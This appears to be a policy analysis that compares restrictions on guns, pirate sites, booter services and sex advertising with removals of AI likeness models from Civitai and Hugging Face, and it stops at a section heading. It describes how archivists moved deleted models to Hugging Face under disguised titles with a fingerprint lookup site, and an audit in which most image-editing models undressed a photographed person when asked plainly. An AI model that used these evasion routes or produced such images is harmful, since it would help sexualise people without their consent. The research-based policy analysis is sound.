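*Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) found that criminals in two poor, high-crime neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side could not easily find a gun, even though Americans owned between 200 and 250 million guns in the mid-2000s. Co-author Sudhir Venkatesh, a sociologist, interviewed hundreds of residents, including gang members, thieves, gun suppliers and the brokers who connect buyers with sellers.

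Brokers mostly sold low-quality pistols for $150 to $350, while similar used guns sold legally online for $50 to $100. They charged $30 to $50 per deal, and between 30 and 40 per cent of their attempted deals fell through. Deals failed when the supplier had no gun, the two sides could not agree on a meeting place, or the broker suspected that the customer was a police officer. Only one of 17 regular thieves could find a gun in less than a week. Ammunition was even scarcer, and one young man paid $50 for ten bullets when the same money would have bought 500 in a shop.

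Cook and colleagues attribute these difficulties to a market that is both illegal and "thin", with few buyers and sellers. They estimate that the area, with about 48,000 residents, had at most 1,400 gun sales a year, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. Cocaine users buy often, so dealers can stand on known corners and build reputations. A gun lasts for years, sellers cannot advertise, and a stranger asking to buy may be a robber or a police informant. Each person who leaves such a market makes it harder for the rest to find someone to trade with.

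The gangs were well placed to sell guns but mostly stayed out of the trade. When police caught a gang member with a gun, they cracked down on the gang, which threatened its much larger income from drugs. This differs from deterring sellers by raising the cost of each gun sale. It worked because the gangs had another business to lose, and most people who upload AI models for free have no such business.

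A girlfriend or wife with a clean record could also buy a gun for someone at a legal shop in the suburbs. But only about 2 per cent of the guns that police confiscated in the neighbourhood were recent purchases by women from dealers in Cook County, which includes Chicago and many of its suburbs. Many residents rarely left their own few blocks, partly because crossing another gang's territory was dangerous. How hard it was to get a gun therefore depended much more on whom people knew and where they felt safe than on how many guns existed nearby.

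Guns were still quite obtainable. Venkatesh interviewed 190 young people who were not in gangs, and 116 of them owned a gun. Of those owners, 40 per cent had got it from a relative. He did not choose his interviewees at random, so these figures are a poor guide to ownership in general. Chicago was also unusual because it had banned most handguns since 1982, but Cook and colleagues found that the ban had not reduced gun ownership. They think low ownership and intensive policing explain the scarcity better. Surveys of people under arrest in 22 cities indicate that many criminals elsewhere also had trouble finding a gun.

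Philip Cook, Susan Parker and Harold Pollack later interviewed 99 inmates of Chicago's main jail, in a study published in 2015. Most of the inmates had obtained guns through friends, family and other people they knew, and few had bought them from a shop or stolen them personally. Both sets of interviews suggest why a check at the shop has so little direct effect on these users.

Model repositories, by contrast, make markets thick, since a stranger can find even an obscure adapter by searching for a name.

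### The existing stock of guns

Controls on new sales take a long time to affect criminals because old guns still work. The average gun that American police trace was first sold more than nine years earlier, according to Hunting Retailer, a trade publication. Cook and colleagues put the number of guns stolen each year in the 1990s at over 500,000. In the Californian records, handguns reported stolen were about nine times as likely as other handguns to turn up in a crime.

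Only 26 to 28 per cent of the guns that police confiscated in Chicago had been sold within the previous three years, which limits how much a new restriction can do. If another control matched Milwaukee's 44 per cent fall in new crime guns and kept it up for three years, the total number of guns reaching criminals would then be only about 12 per cent lower, even if no one replaced a missing new gun with an old one.

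An old gun may have reached its current owner only recently, however. Hunting Retailer describes a survey of Chicago inmates that measured how long before the crime offenders had acquired their guns. That study argued that better enforcement of gun transaction laws "may have a quick and pervasive effect" on gun violence. The argument depends on criminals acquiring guns frequently, even if the guns are old. If they do, a control on private transfers could act much faster than a control on new sales, though the results from California and the other states show how hard it is to make private sellers comply.

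### Gun kits

Gun kits let buyers avoid background checks, licences and dealers. Federal law treats a gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm in its own right, but kit companies sold that part nearly finished and argued that it was not yet a firearm. Customers therefore needed no check, and the guns they assembled had no serial number or record of sale, according to the gun-control group Giffords. The California Department of Justice accuses such companies of selling "skip-the-background-check products" without warning customers that using them as intended would be a crime in the state. Methamphetamine producers had avoided the law in much the same way by switching from restricted ephedrine powder to unrestricted tablets.

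In August 2022 a new federal rule extended the law to many of these kits, covering those that buyers could readily turn into working guns. It required commercial sellers to hold a licence, mark the parts with serial numbers and check their customers. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, finding it valid for at least some kits. One kit in the case, sold as "Buy Build Shoot", had taken a first-time user 21 minutes to assemble. The court left the status of less complete parts for later cases.

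Police sent federal authorities about 1,600 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and about 27,000 in 2023. The numbers kept rising after the rule took effect, but average growth slowed from about 85 per cent a year between 2017 and 2021 to about 19 per cent a year between 2021 and 2023. One would expect this pattern if the rule restricted new supply while people went on using the kits they already had.

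Several other things could have produced the same slowdown. Gun violence rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then declined. Police also became better at recognising and reporting home-made guns, which would have inflated the early growth more than the later growth. Several states passed their own restrictions on kits. A federal court struck down the national rule in mid-2023, and the Supreme Court reinstated it a few weeks later pending a final decision. A fall in kit guns would also not necessarily mean that fewer criminals were armed, since some buyers could turn to stolen guns or private sellers. A person with a 3D printer can also make a frame from a digital design without buying a kit.

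## Do restrictions work on files and online services that can be copied?

A company has to manufacture and ship every gun kit it sells, but it can publish a design for a printable gun once and let others copy it. These designs and pirated films are the closest precedents outside AI for model files. Websites that sell attacks on other computers or carry advertisements are closer to hosted inference, because they have to keep running. Researchers have measured the effects of restrictions much better for films and websites than for gun designs.

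### Printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. Within days the US State Department told the group to take the files down, because posting them online might count as exporting arms without a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

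Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its freedom of speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish, but several states persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to stop the files from going online. Wilson then offered to sell them by post on memory sticks, which the ruling did not forbid. Federal rules now require a licence to post ready-to-print files for a gun's frame or receiver on the open internet. None of these restrictions affected people who already had the Liberator files.

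Recent measures also target design sites and printers. In July 2025 Thingiverse, a large site for sharing printable designs, adopted automated screening for gun files at the request of the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg. California tightened its law on distributing gun design code that October. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring printer makers to build in technology that blocks gun printing. A block inside the printer could affect people who already have a file, which screening by a website cannot. But it would have to recognise a gun part from its shape, and some owners could replace the printer's software.

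The number of downloads reveals little about how often printed guns are used in crime. The Liberator was a single-shot pistol, and most American criminals had easier ways to get a better gun. Newer designs combine a printed frame with metal parts and are more reliable. Police said the pistol they found on the man arrested for the December 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, appeared to be 3D-printed. In Germany, the man who attacked a synagogue in Halle in 2019 carried home-made weapons, some with printed parts, which jammed repeatedly. These cases show that criminals use printed guns, but not how often. American tracing figures for home-made guns count printed guns together with guns built from kits, so they cannot show whether restricting the files has made any difference.

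### Blocking pirate sites

British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate film sites in three waves, which differed mainly in the number of sites. The first, in 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site in the country. The second covered 19 more sites in November 2013, and the third added another 53 a year later. The six providers involved served about 98 per cent of the market. The blocks did not remove any films from the internet, and people could get round them by using a mirror site or a VPN (virtual private network), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

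*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used records from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. Everyone faced the same blocks, but they mattered more to people who had used the blocked sites heavily, so the study tested whether heavy users changed their behaviour more than light users did. The table gives average monthly visits per person in the heaviest-using group, before and after each wave of blocking.

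| Wave | Blocked sites | Other pirate sites | Paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (1 site) | 231 → 12 | 96 → 115 | 2.7 → 2.0 |
| 2013 (19 sites) | 52 → 5 | 15 → 9 | 3.9 → 6.8 |
| 2014 (53 sites) | 85 → 16 | 179 → 62 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

After the first block, heavy users visited other pirate sites more often but didn't increase their visits to paid sites. After the second and third waves of blocks, piracy fell overall, and Danaher and colleagues estimate that affected users made 7 to 12 per cent more visits to paid streaming sites. The 2014 blocks also led to new paid subscriptions. Most affected users had visited paid sites only one to three times a month, so the average gain was well under one visit a month.

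Their explanation is that blocking one site leaves users with others they already know and trust. When many sites are blocked at once, a user is less likely to know one that still works, and has to search for one, learn to use it and risk downloading malware. A cheap legal service then looks more attractive.

That account is plausible, but people who lost The Pirate Bay in 2012 also had less to switch to than people did in 2014, because Netflix launched in Britain only in January 2012, a few months before the first block. It is also uncertain how much piracy moved to other sites in 2012. Other pirate sites gained about 19 visits per heavy user, while The Pirate Bay lost about 220. Users may have downloaded more on each visit, which cannot be seen in the data, but the figures do not establish that all the piracy moved. However, a Dutch study that Danaher and colleagues cite found no lasting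 fall in total piracy after Dutch providers blocked the same site.

The 2014 figures could exaggerate the fall in piracy. The group of heaviest users contained only 122 people, chosen because they had visited the blocked sites so often in the preceding months, and some would probably have cut back anyway after an unusually busy period. That would not explain why they used paid sites more. The film industry also has an interest in the result. An earlier version by Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) discloses that their research centre received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, and states that the research was independent.

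Closing a site that only holds links can achieve less than blocking it. Kino.to was a major German site that linked to films stored elsewhere. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) studied its unexpected closure by comparing the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries. Users quickly switched to other unlicensed sites, and the closure did little to increase legal viewing. News coverage even seems to have attracted new users to piracy, since people who had never used kino.to visited pirate sites more after reading about the closure. An earlier version, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, describes a short-lived fall in piracy followed by the rapid arrival of new sites. The market became much more fragmented, which could make the next closure less effective.

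The closure of Megaupload had a larger effect because the site stored the films themselves. It held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, and when it went offline, links to it on many other sites stopped working. One study cited by Danaher and colleagues found that digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. Replacing the stored files took pirates far more work than copying a list of links, which they could do in an afternoon. Model repositories also store the files themselves, in this case the weights, although a popular model will also be on thousands of private computers.

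Danaher and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched more films legally when a search engine ranked pirate links lower. Taking a model out of a repository's rankings may reduce casual use in the same way.

### Attacks for hire

Booters are websites that carry out denial-of-service attacks for paying customers, flooding a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription costs about $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young and have little technical skill, and typical uses include knocking an opponent out of an online game or disrupting a school exam. Customers never receive the tools used in the attack, so when police seize a booter, it should stop working for all of them at once.

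In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy machines, which booters mistook for computers they could exploit, to measure attacks. They analysed the weekly totals as an interrupted time series, allowing for seasonal swings. The largest police action they studied came in December 2018, when the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests. It immediately put seven booters out of business, including two of the three largest. Attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks, after which the surviving large booter held about 60 per cent of the market.

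In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same action using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and saw one booter quickly reopen at a new address.

Police tried again on a larger scale four years later, on 14 December 2022, when they seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of all those operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, some of whom had helped police choose the targets, found in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that 25 of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most returned under nearly the same name but drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before. Worldwide attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent but recovered within about six weeks. A second wave in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, typically within two days,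 and the number of attacks did not clearly change.

The last column of the table multiplies each fall by its duration, to show how many ordinary weeks' worth of attacks the action prevented.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police close one booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
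| FBI seizes 15 addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 2.4 |
| Police seize 13 addresses, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | – |

These estimates are uncertain, and some are probably too high. Attacks often fall around Christmas, and in 2021 two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used showed a significant fall without any police action, so they treat their figure for December 2022 as an upper limit. Collier and colleagues first looked for unexplained drops in the data and then matched them to events, so some of the matches may be coincidences. Their results by country are some evidence against this. For example, attacks on American and German targets fell after the Webstresser closure, but attacks on Russian targets did not change significantly. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four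 weeks, apparently in revenge because Dutch police had led the operation.

The longest effect in the table followed an advertising ban rather than the seizure of a booter. HackForums, a large hacking forum, banned booter adverts and closed the section that carried them. Existing customers could still use the services they knew, but newcomers had lost the main place to find one. A replacement forum opened a few months later and had gained almost 800 members by the time it closed in 2018. Other events that autumn may have contributed to the effect, since police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS, a leading booter, the month before the ban.

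Seizing half of all booters did so little partly because two large ones stayed open through both waves. These two accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported on their own sites. Smaller new services then supplied much of the recovery. Across the two waves, about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited another one, so many users already had an alternative in mind. But few users took precautions, with only about 2 per cent of visits coming through a VPN or similar service and none through Tor. A modest obstacle might well stop such users if no easy alternative is left.

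Payment restrictions had a mixed effect. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the arrests.

The cheapest measure was a British advertising campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising, levelled off while attacks on American targets kept growing, but they began rising again soon after the campaign ended. The data record the victims' locations but not the attackers', so the comparison assumes that British users mostly attacked people in Britain. Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts elsewhere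 in Europe had mixed results.

Police have since made warnings a larger part of their operations. In April 2026, police forces from 21 countries took down 53 web addresses and sent more than 75,000 emails and letters to suspected users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). By then, American authorities had seized more than 100 addresses in four years. Yet when the U.S. Justice Department announced its own seizures that month, it acknowledged that booters "have continued to proliferate".

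### Sex advertising after Backpage

In spring 2018 the United States lost its two largest sites for advertising commercial sex within two weeks. Congress had just passed FOSTA, a law that removed legal immunity from websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Craigslist, a classified-ads site, closed its personals section on 23 March. On 6 April the Justice Department seized Backpage, the market leader, after charging its founders with money laundering. President Trump signed FOSTA only on 11 April, so the seizure did not depend on the new law. Because these events came so close together, it is hard to separate the effects of the law from those of losing the two sites.

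Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared 153 American cities by how heavily people there had used Backpage and Craigslist. By the seventh month, each advertisement lost from either site had led to about 0.73 more on other sites. Total advertising and visits returned to near their old levels within six months, and more than three-quarters of the additional advertisements were on sites outside American jurisdiction. Some sites also changed their registration from the United States to an address abroad.

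Replacements were easy to find. Google searches for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site" more than quadrupled in late April, and nearly all the surviving sites appeared in the first 20 results. They looked much like the old ones, with advertisements sorted by city.

The study found no significant change in reported trafficking, prostitution arrests, killings of women or rapes. Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, takes this as evidence against the law. However, only the rape estimate is precise enough to rule out a large change. The estimate for trafficking is a fall of 2.5 per cent, but the study's margin of error gives a range from roughly a third lower to more than a quarter higher. The range for killings of women is from about 23 per cent lower to 20 per cent higher. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that reported cases are an incomplete record of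 trafficking.

Critics had predicted that the closures would endanger sex workers, who used online advertising to screen clients before meeting them. Earlier research had linked the arrival of Craigslist's sex advertisements to a 10 to 17 per cent fall in killings of women. Hacking//Hustling's *Erased*, a study led by sex workers, examined what had happened to people in the trade since Backpage closed. Its online survey had 98 participants. Among those who relied on sex work for income, 72.5 per cent reported more economic instability and 33.8 per cent reported more violence from clients, according to The Daily Dot.

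The survey was small and relied on volunteers, so it cannot show how common these experiences were, and it had no comparison group. But police figures on killings and rapes would miss lost income, lost housing and unreported assaults, so the two studies are compatible. Later evidence suggests that the restrictions spread beyond advertising sites. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a 2024 survey of 440 sex workers in which almost 80 per cent had lost an account on at least one platform, including social media and payment services. Nearly 90 per cent of those who had lost an account then earned less.

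The shift of traffic abroad therefore burdened people who had been using the sites lawfully or for their own safety. Zeng and colleagues suggest blocking many sites through internet providers instead, because a provider can block a foreign site that American police cannot seize, but they say they do not know whether this would work for trafficking. Users would also lack a legal substitute like the one Netflix offered people who pirated films.

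### Age checks on pornography sites

Age-verification laws show what can happen when one large site obeys a restriction and another ignores it. In January 2023, Louisiana became the first American state to require pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and many others followed. Pornhub, one of the largest sites, withdrew from most of these states, while its rival XVideos stayed available without checks.

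David Lang and colleagues (2025) used synthetic controls to compare Google searches in states with and without age-verification laws. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51 per cent, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1 per cent and searches for VPNs by 23.6 per cent. These percentages are measured from different starting levels, so they cannot be added up to find the net effect on viewing. Google's figures also combine adults with the children the laws were meant to protect, so the fall in searches for Pornhub could reflect children giving up or adults switching sites to avoid showing an identity document.

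Even with those limits, the study is evidence that restrictions followed only by the more responsible companies can send users to sites that also have weaker rules on other matters, such as whether the people in a video agreed to its publication. The same could happen if a large model repository began checking users while smaller ones did not.

### Copied files and running services

The order against the Liberator could only affect people who had not yet downloaded it. Seizing a booter interrupts everyone who was using it, including customers who had paid for months in advance. Pirated films fall between these cases. A downloaded film works for as long as its owner keeps it, but most people want to watch something new, so they have to return to the sites, where they face the blocks again. People who always want the latest AI model are in a similar position, while those satisfied with the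 model they have are more like people who had already downloaded the Liberator files.

Services also depend on more companies than files do. A booter needs a web address, servers, a way to take payments and somewhere to find customers, and pressure on any of these can disrupt it. But most of them are easy to replace, and some booters returned within a day. Their operators could not recover their customers as quickly. Losing customers hurt individual booters but did not lastingly reduce attacks, because the customers found other sellers or new sellers entered the market.

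The distinction between files and services is less clear for AI than for guns or films, because a published model is both a file and the main component of a service. If police close a website that runs an open-weight model, its operator can load the same weights on another server, and so can a competitor with no connection to the first site. The closure still affects customers who cannot run the model themselves, until they find a replacement site.

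## What happened when repositories removed models of real people?

Until May 2025, Civitai was the main public source of AI models made to reproduce a particular person's likeness. It then banned them, and within two months its users had put thousands of copies on Hugging Face. The models stayed available, but nobody appears to have measured whether fewer people obtained or used them after the ban. Hugging Face also runs image-editing tools on its own servers, and it has far more control over those than over files that people download.

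### The models before the ban

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the listing of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total since the site opened in November 2022. Four-fifths were adapters. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024, the last month in the data.

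Hawkins and colleagues then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these reproduced a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face. According to online tutorials, making an adapter took about 20 photographs and as little as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Some of the people were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

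Tags and descriptions are a rough guide to what a model is for, because uploaders choose them. The count of 34,439 misses untagged models and may include some that depict nobody real. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models to see what they produced. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). These figures could greatly understate sexual use. Civitai's rules at the time allowed models of real people but banned sexual images of them, so uploaders had a reason to keep explicit words out of a listing.

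The closer study of 15,349 models also left out any on Civitai with fewer than 250 downloads. An adapter made to abuse a classmate or a former partner would rarely be downloaded that many times, so the results probably describe the risk to famous women better than the risk to women who aren't public figures.

Civitai also let users pay one another for models and images through requests called bounties. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They identified 323 requests for the likeness of a real person, of which 289 concerned women and 24 were openly sexual. Bounties of all kinds paid about $5 to $6 on average, though some users arranged further payments that are not in the data.

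### How Civitai came to ban them

Civitai first prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them. Its enforcement had already been inconsistent. The site was supposed to show a notice on bounties for real people saying that only non-sexual images were allowed, but Ghosh and colleagues found it missing from 10 of the 24 openly sexual ones.

Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai then stopped users from making money on content featuring real people and made that content harder to find in April 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy its card processor, which cut the site off the next month. Card payments were to stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and Civitai announced the same day that it would ban all models of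 real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that the company also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models, which also gave everyone else time to copy them. Earlier in May, when users saw the rules tightening, they had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord. They shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches, and by July their channel had hundreds of members.

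Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. The earlier count, which ended in December 2024 and relied on a single tag, was 34,439. They gave their list to a reporter at 404 Media, who found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face in July 2025.

Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found these copies, because the uploaders had given them titles such as "Test model". People found them through a separate website that the archivists had built. There, they could enter a deleted model's name, old address or digital fingerprint (a code computed from the file's contents) and get a link to the disguised copy.

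Other users moved their models to Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai. In July 2025 Tensor.Art also restricted models of celebrities, at least temporarily, and blamed payment processors too, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies can therefore close several distribution channels within a few months, which repositories acting alone rarely do. But payment companies had less influence over Hugging Face, which does not depend on selling sexual content.

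### What the copies prove

The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. The reporter could find only copies that the archivists' site listed, so more may have survived on private computers or file-sharing networks. Even if every model survived somewhere, the ban could still have reduced the number of people who obtained one. Before May 2025, a visitor could type a name into Civitai and see sample pictures at once. Afterwards, the visitor first had to learn that the archive existed. This may have made the models much harder to get for newcomers, though it made little difference to members of the Discord channel.

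The archivists may have saved the most popular models first, in which case a tenth of the files could meet much more than a tenth of the demand. But a few hundred of the most popular models would not have been enough to meet the demand. In the data that Hawkins and colleagues collected, the 100 most downloaded celebrity models had 1.43 million downloads, less than 10 per cent of the total. The rest were spread over more than 34,000 other models.

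Later studies confirm that deleted models survived, but they do not show how many people used them. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised for harmful purposes and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. The original site had banned about 12 per cent of these, but people could still get them through an archive. Only 935 of the total reproduced real people. This figure is not comparable with the earlier count of 34,439, because Wang and colleagues searched for a short list of keywords instead of collecting everything under a tag. They also report only lifetime downloads, without separating out those made after the ban.

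In Wang and colleagues' data, 62 per cent of the harmful models dated to April 2025 were on an archive site, and nearly four-fifths of those had arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after an earlier rule change there. They describe this as a migration, but it looks more like somebody copied the models in bulk to preserve them. Uploaders had not left Civitai, where the number of new harmful models barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

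In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed links that users posted in early 2026 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for sexual images of real women. They found 1,451 models described as sexual, nearly all of them on one archive site. The original host had deleted 63 per cent of the archived models at least once. This does not mean that 63 per cent of deleted models survive, because the study counted only links that still worked and so excluded models that had disappeared completely.

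The best evidence that the ban made models harder to get is one user's complaint in *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 282,154 posts made on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. In July, the user wrote that people had needed to make new adapters privately since the Civitai ban, and that adapters for two particular celebrities could not be found. Mentions of models, adapters and similar resources on the board rose briefly in July and August, which Medeiros and colleagues interpret as "possible displacement" from Civitai. But their data begin after the ban, so the rise cannot be compared with the level before it.

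People on the board who could not make images themselves seldom got one by asking. The researchers counted 17,702 requests for images, of which only 62 received one in reply. The true number may be higher, because the software that labelled the posts used only their text. Again, there is no figure from before the ban for comparison. Some users learned to make images instead. Of 71 named users who started posting their own during the study, 40 had previously exchanged messages with someone who shared guides or technical advice. Medeiros and colleagues see the people who share this advice as a promising target for enforcement. Their case would be stronger if they had also shown how often users who never made images had been in touch with the same people.

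In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that extra friction reduces harm even when it cannot prevent misuse, and they describe repositories as critical bottlenecks. This is plausible for Civitai, but there appear to be no data on downloads, paid requests or prices after May 2025 to test it. The bounty data stop four months before the ban. Ghosh and colleagues have published their code, so someone could repeat the collection and see whether requests for models of real people stopped, continued in disguise or became more expensive. A full test would also need monthly download counts for the copies on Hugging Face and would have to account for people hoarding models before the ban.

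### Who the ban could protect

A fall in downloads of these adapters would not necessarily have meant fewer victims. Making an adapter for one person takes perhaps 20 photographs, but newer methods need only one and no model of that person. Some edit the photograph to remove the clothes, and others turn it into a short video. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual images and videos on the 4chan board over 41 days. Just under 56 per cent of these depicted people who were not celebrities, as did 60 per cent of the videos.

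Cui and colleagues contrast this with an earlier figure of 4.7 per cent and conclude that abuse has shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. Part of the difference must come from where researchers looked. Earlier work covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets, whereas anyone on the 4chan board could post a photograph of someone they knew. The software that sorted celebrities from other people was also right only 88 per cent of the time in a test on 100 images, so the true share of ordinary people may be somewhat lower. Even so, a ban on ready-made adapters could have done little for ordinary people, because hardly anyone had published adapters of them.

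Celebrities had more to gain from removals than other people did. On the 4chan board, 36 per cent of the fully synthetic images of celebrities were made with a version of Stable Diffusion for which people have made many celebrity adapters, compared with 18 per cent of those showing other people. This suggests that ready-made adapters still mattered for images of famous women in 2026, and that removing them more thoroughly might have had some effect.

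The ban also removed models with legitimate uses. Two of the removed models that 404 Media traced to Hugging Face reproduced the likeness of Vladimir Putin, which people might well want to use for satire. Such models seem to have been a small minority. None of the model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned consent from the person depicted.

### What Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face bans sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. In July 2025, a week after the 404 Media report, a journalist found dozens of adapters there whose filenames made their pornographic purpose plain. One, which had been on the site for almost five months, produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some but not all of the models after receiving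 a list of links. The company did not ban the few users who had uploaded most of the material.

In June 2026 most of those users still had accounts, but some or all of their models were gone, including the one of the teenage-looking actress. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes a different user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of prominent political figures, including sitting members of Congress. Hugging Face had not responded when the article was published, and the article mentions no removals. The company had therefore acted on specific complaints but had not kept similar models off the site.

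Hugging Face could probably remove more of these models without inspecting millions of files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories owned by only 424 accounts. About a third of these repositories held more than 100 model files each. The archive site listed the models but relied on Hugging Face to store many of the files, so deleting them there would break the archive's links. The closure of Megaupload similarly broke links on sites that pointed to its pirated films.

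Hugging Face could also compare its files with the fingerprints of models that Civitai deleted. The reporter at 404 Media found 5,000 copies in much the same way, using a spreadsheet and the archivists' own website. The method catches only exact copies, because any change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, but many archivists want exact copies and might not bother to alter thousands of files. Archivists also keep spare copies. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files, so removing only one would have left all of those files available.

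Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should focus on stopping harmful models from being published, because deletion comes too late. This is sound advice for popular models, but deletion may still work for an obscure adapter if a moderator finds it within days.

### Tools that run on Hugging Face's own servers

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small programs that let visitors try a model in a web browser without downloading it. It hosted about 1.5 million of them in July 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) audited some of them for the research group AI Forensics.

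The researchers began with the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent had any check on their output, and none checked the photographs or instructions users submitted. The researchers then asked each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph. Seven did so in response to a plain request.

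Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent (roughly 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, who was nearly always a woman, and 6.7 per cent (about 50) targeted a child. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6 per cent of all requests.

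This is unusually direct evidence of what people try to do with such tools, but it cannot show how common the abuse is. Bouchaud and Semenzin did not record who sent each request, so a few persistent people could account for many of them. The error message may have added to the repeat requests by prompting users to reword a request and try again. Another AI model classified the requests, and the published report gives no accuracy figure for it. It was also unclear how many of the photographs showed real people.

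Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they did not present their Spaces as sexual tools. The true share could just as easily be lower, because someone whose request other tools have refused may try every new image editor, while a person who wants to remove a background is likely to stay with one that works. The check of source code could also miss a safeguard built into the model itself, but the test of nine models suggests that such safeguards were uncommon.

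Two days after AI Forensics published the audit, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain itself. In her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she noted that the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors used. The company had also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was technically impossible.

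That may be true of a single filter for every Space, because each is a separate program by a different author. It is a weak excuse for not checking popular image editors. Hugging Face could test each one on an artificial photograph, as the auditors did with the models, and suspend any that undressed the person until its author added a filter. Such filters already exist, and the few Spaces that had one mostly used a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. People who download Stable Diffusion can easily switch that filter off, as Kamachee and colleagues point out, but visitors to a Space cannot change the program on the server.

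Suspending a Space also affects all its users at once, as seizing a booter does. Some would switch to one of the many commercial "nudify" websites, which can charge as little as six cents an image. Others could download the model behind the Space, if they had a suitable computer and knew how to set it up. Many of the people in AI Forensics' sample may have lacked the computer or the knowledge, since they had chosen a free tool that needed no installation. A badly designed filter would also interfere with the remaining 27 per cent of requests, which were for ordinary jobs such as restoring an old picture.

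### Laws against the models themselves

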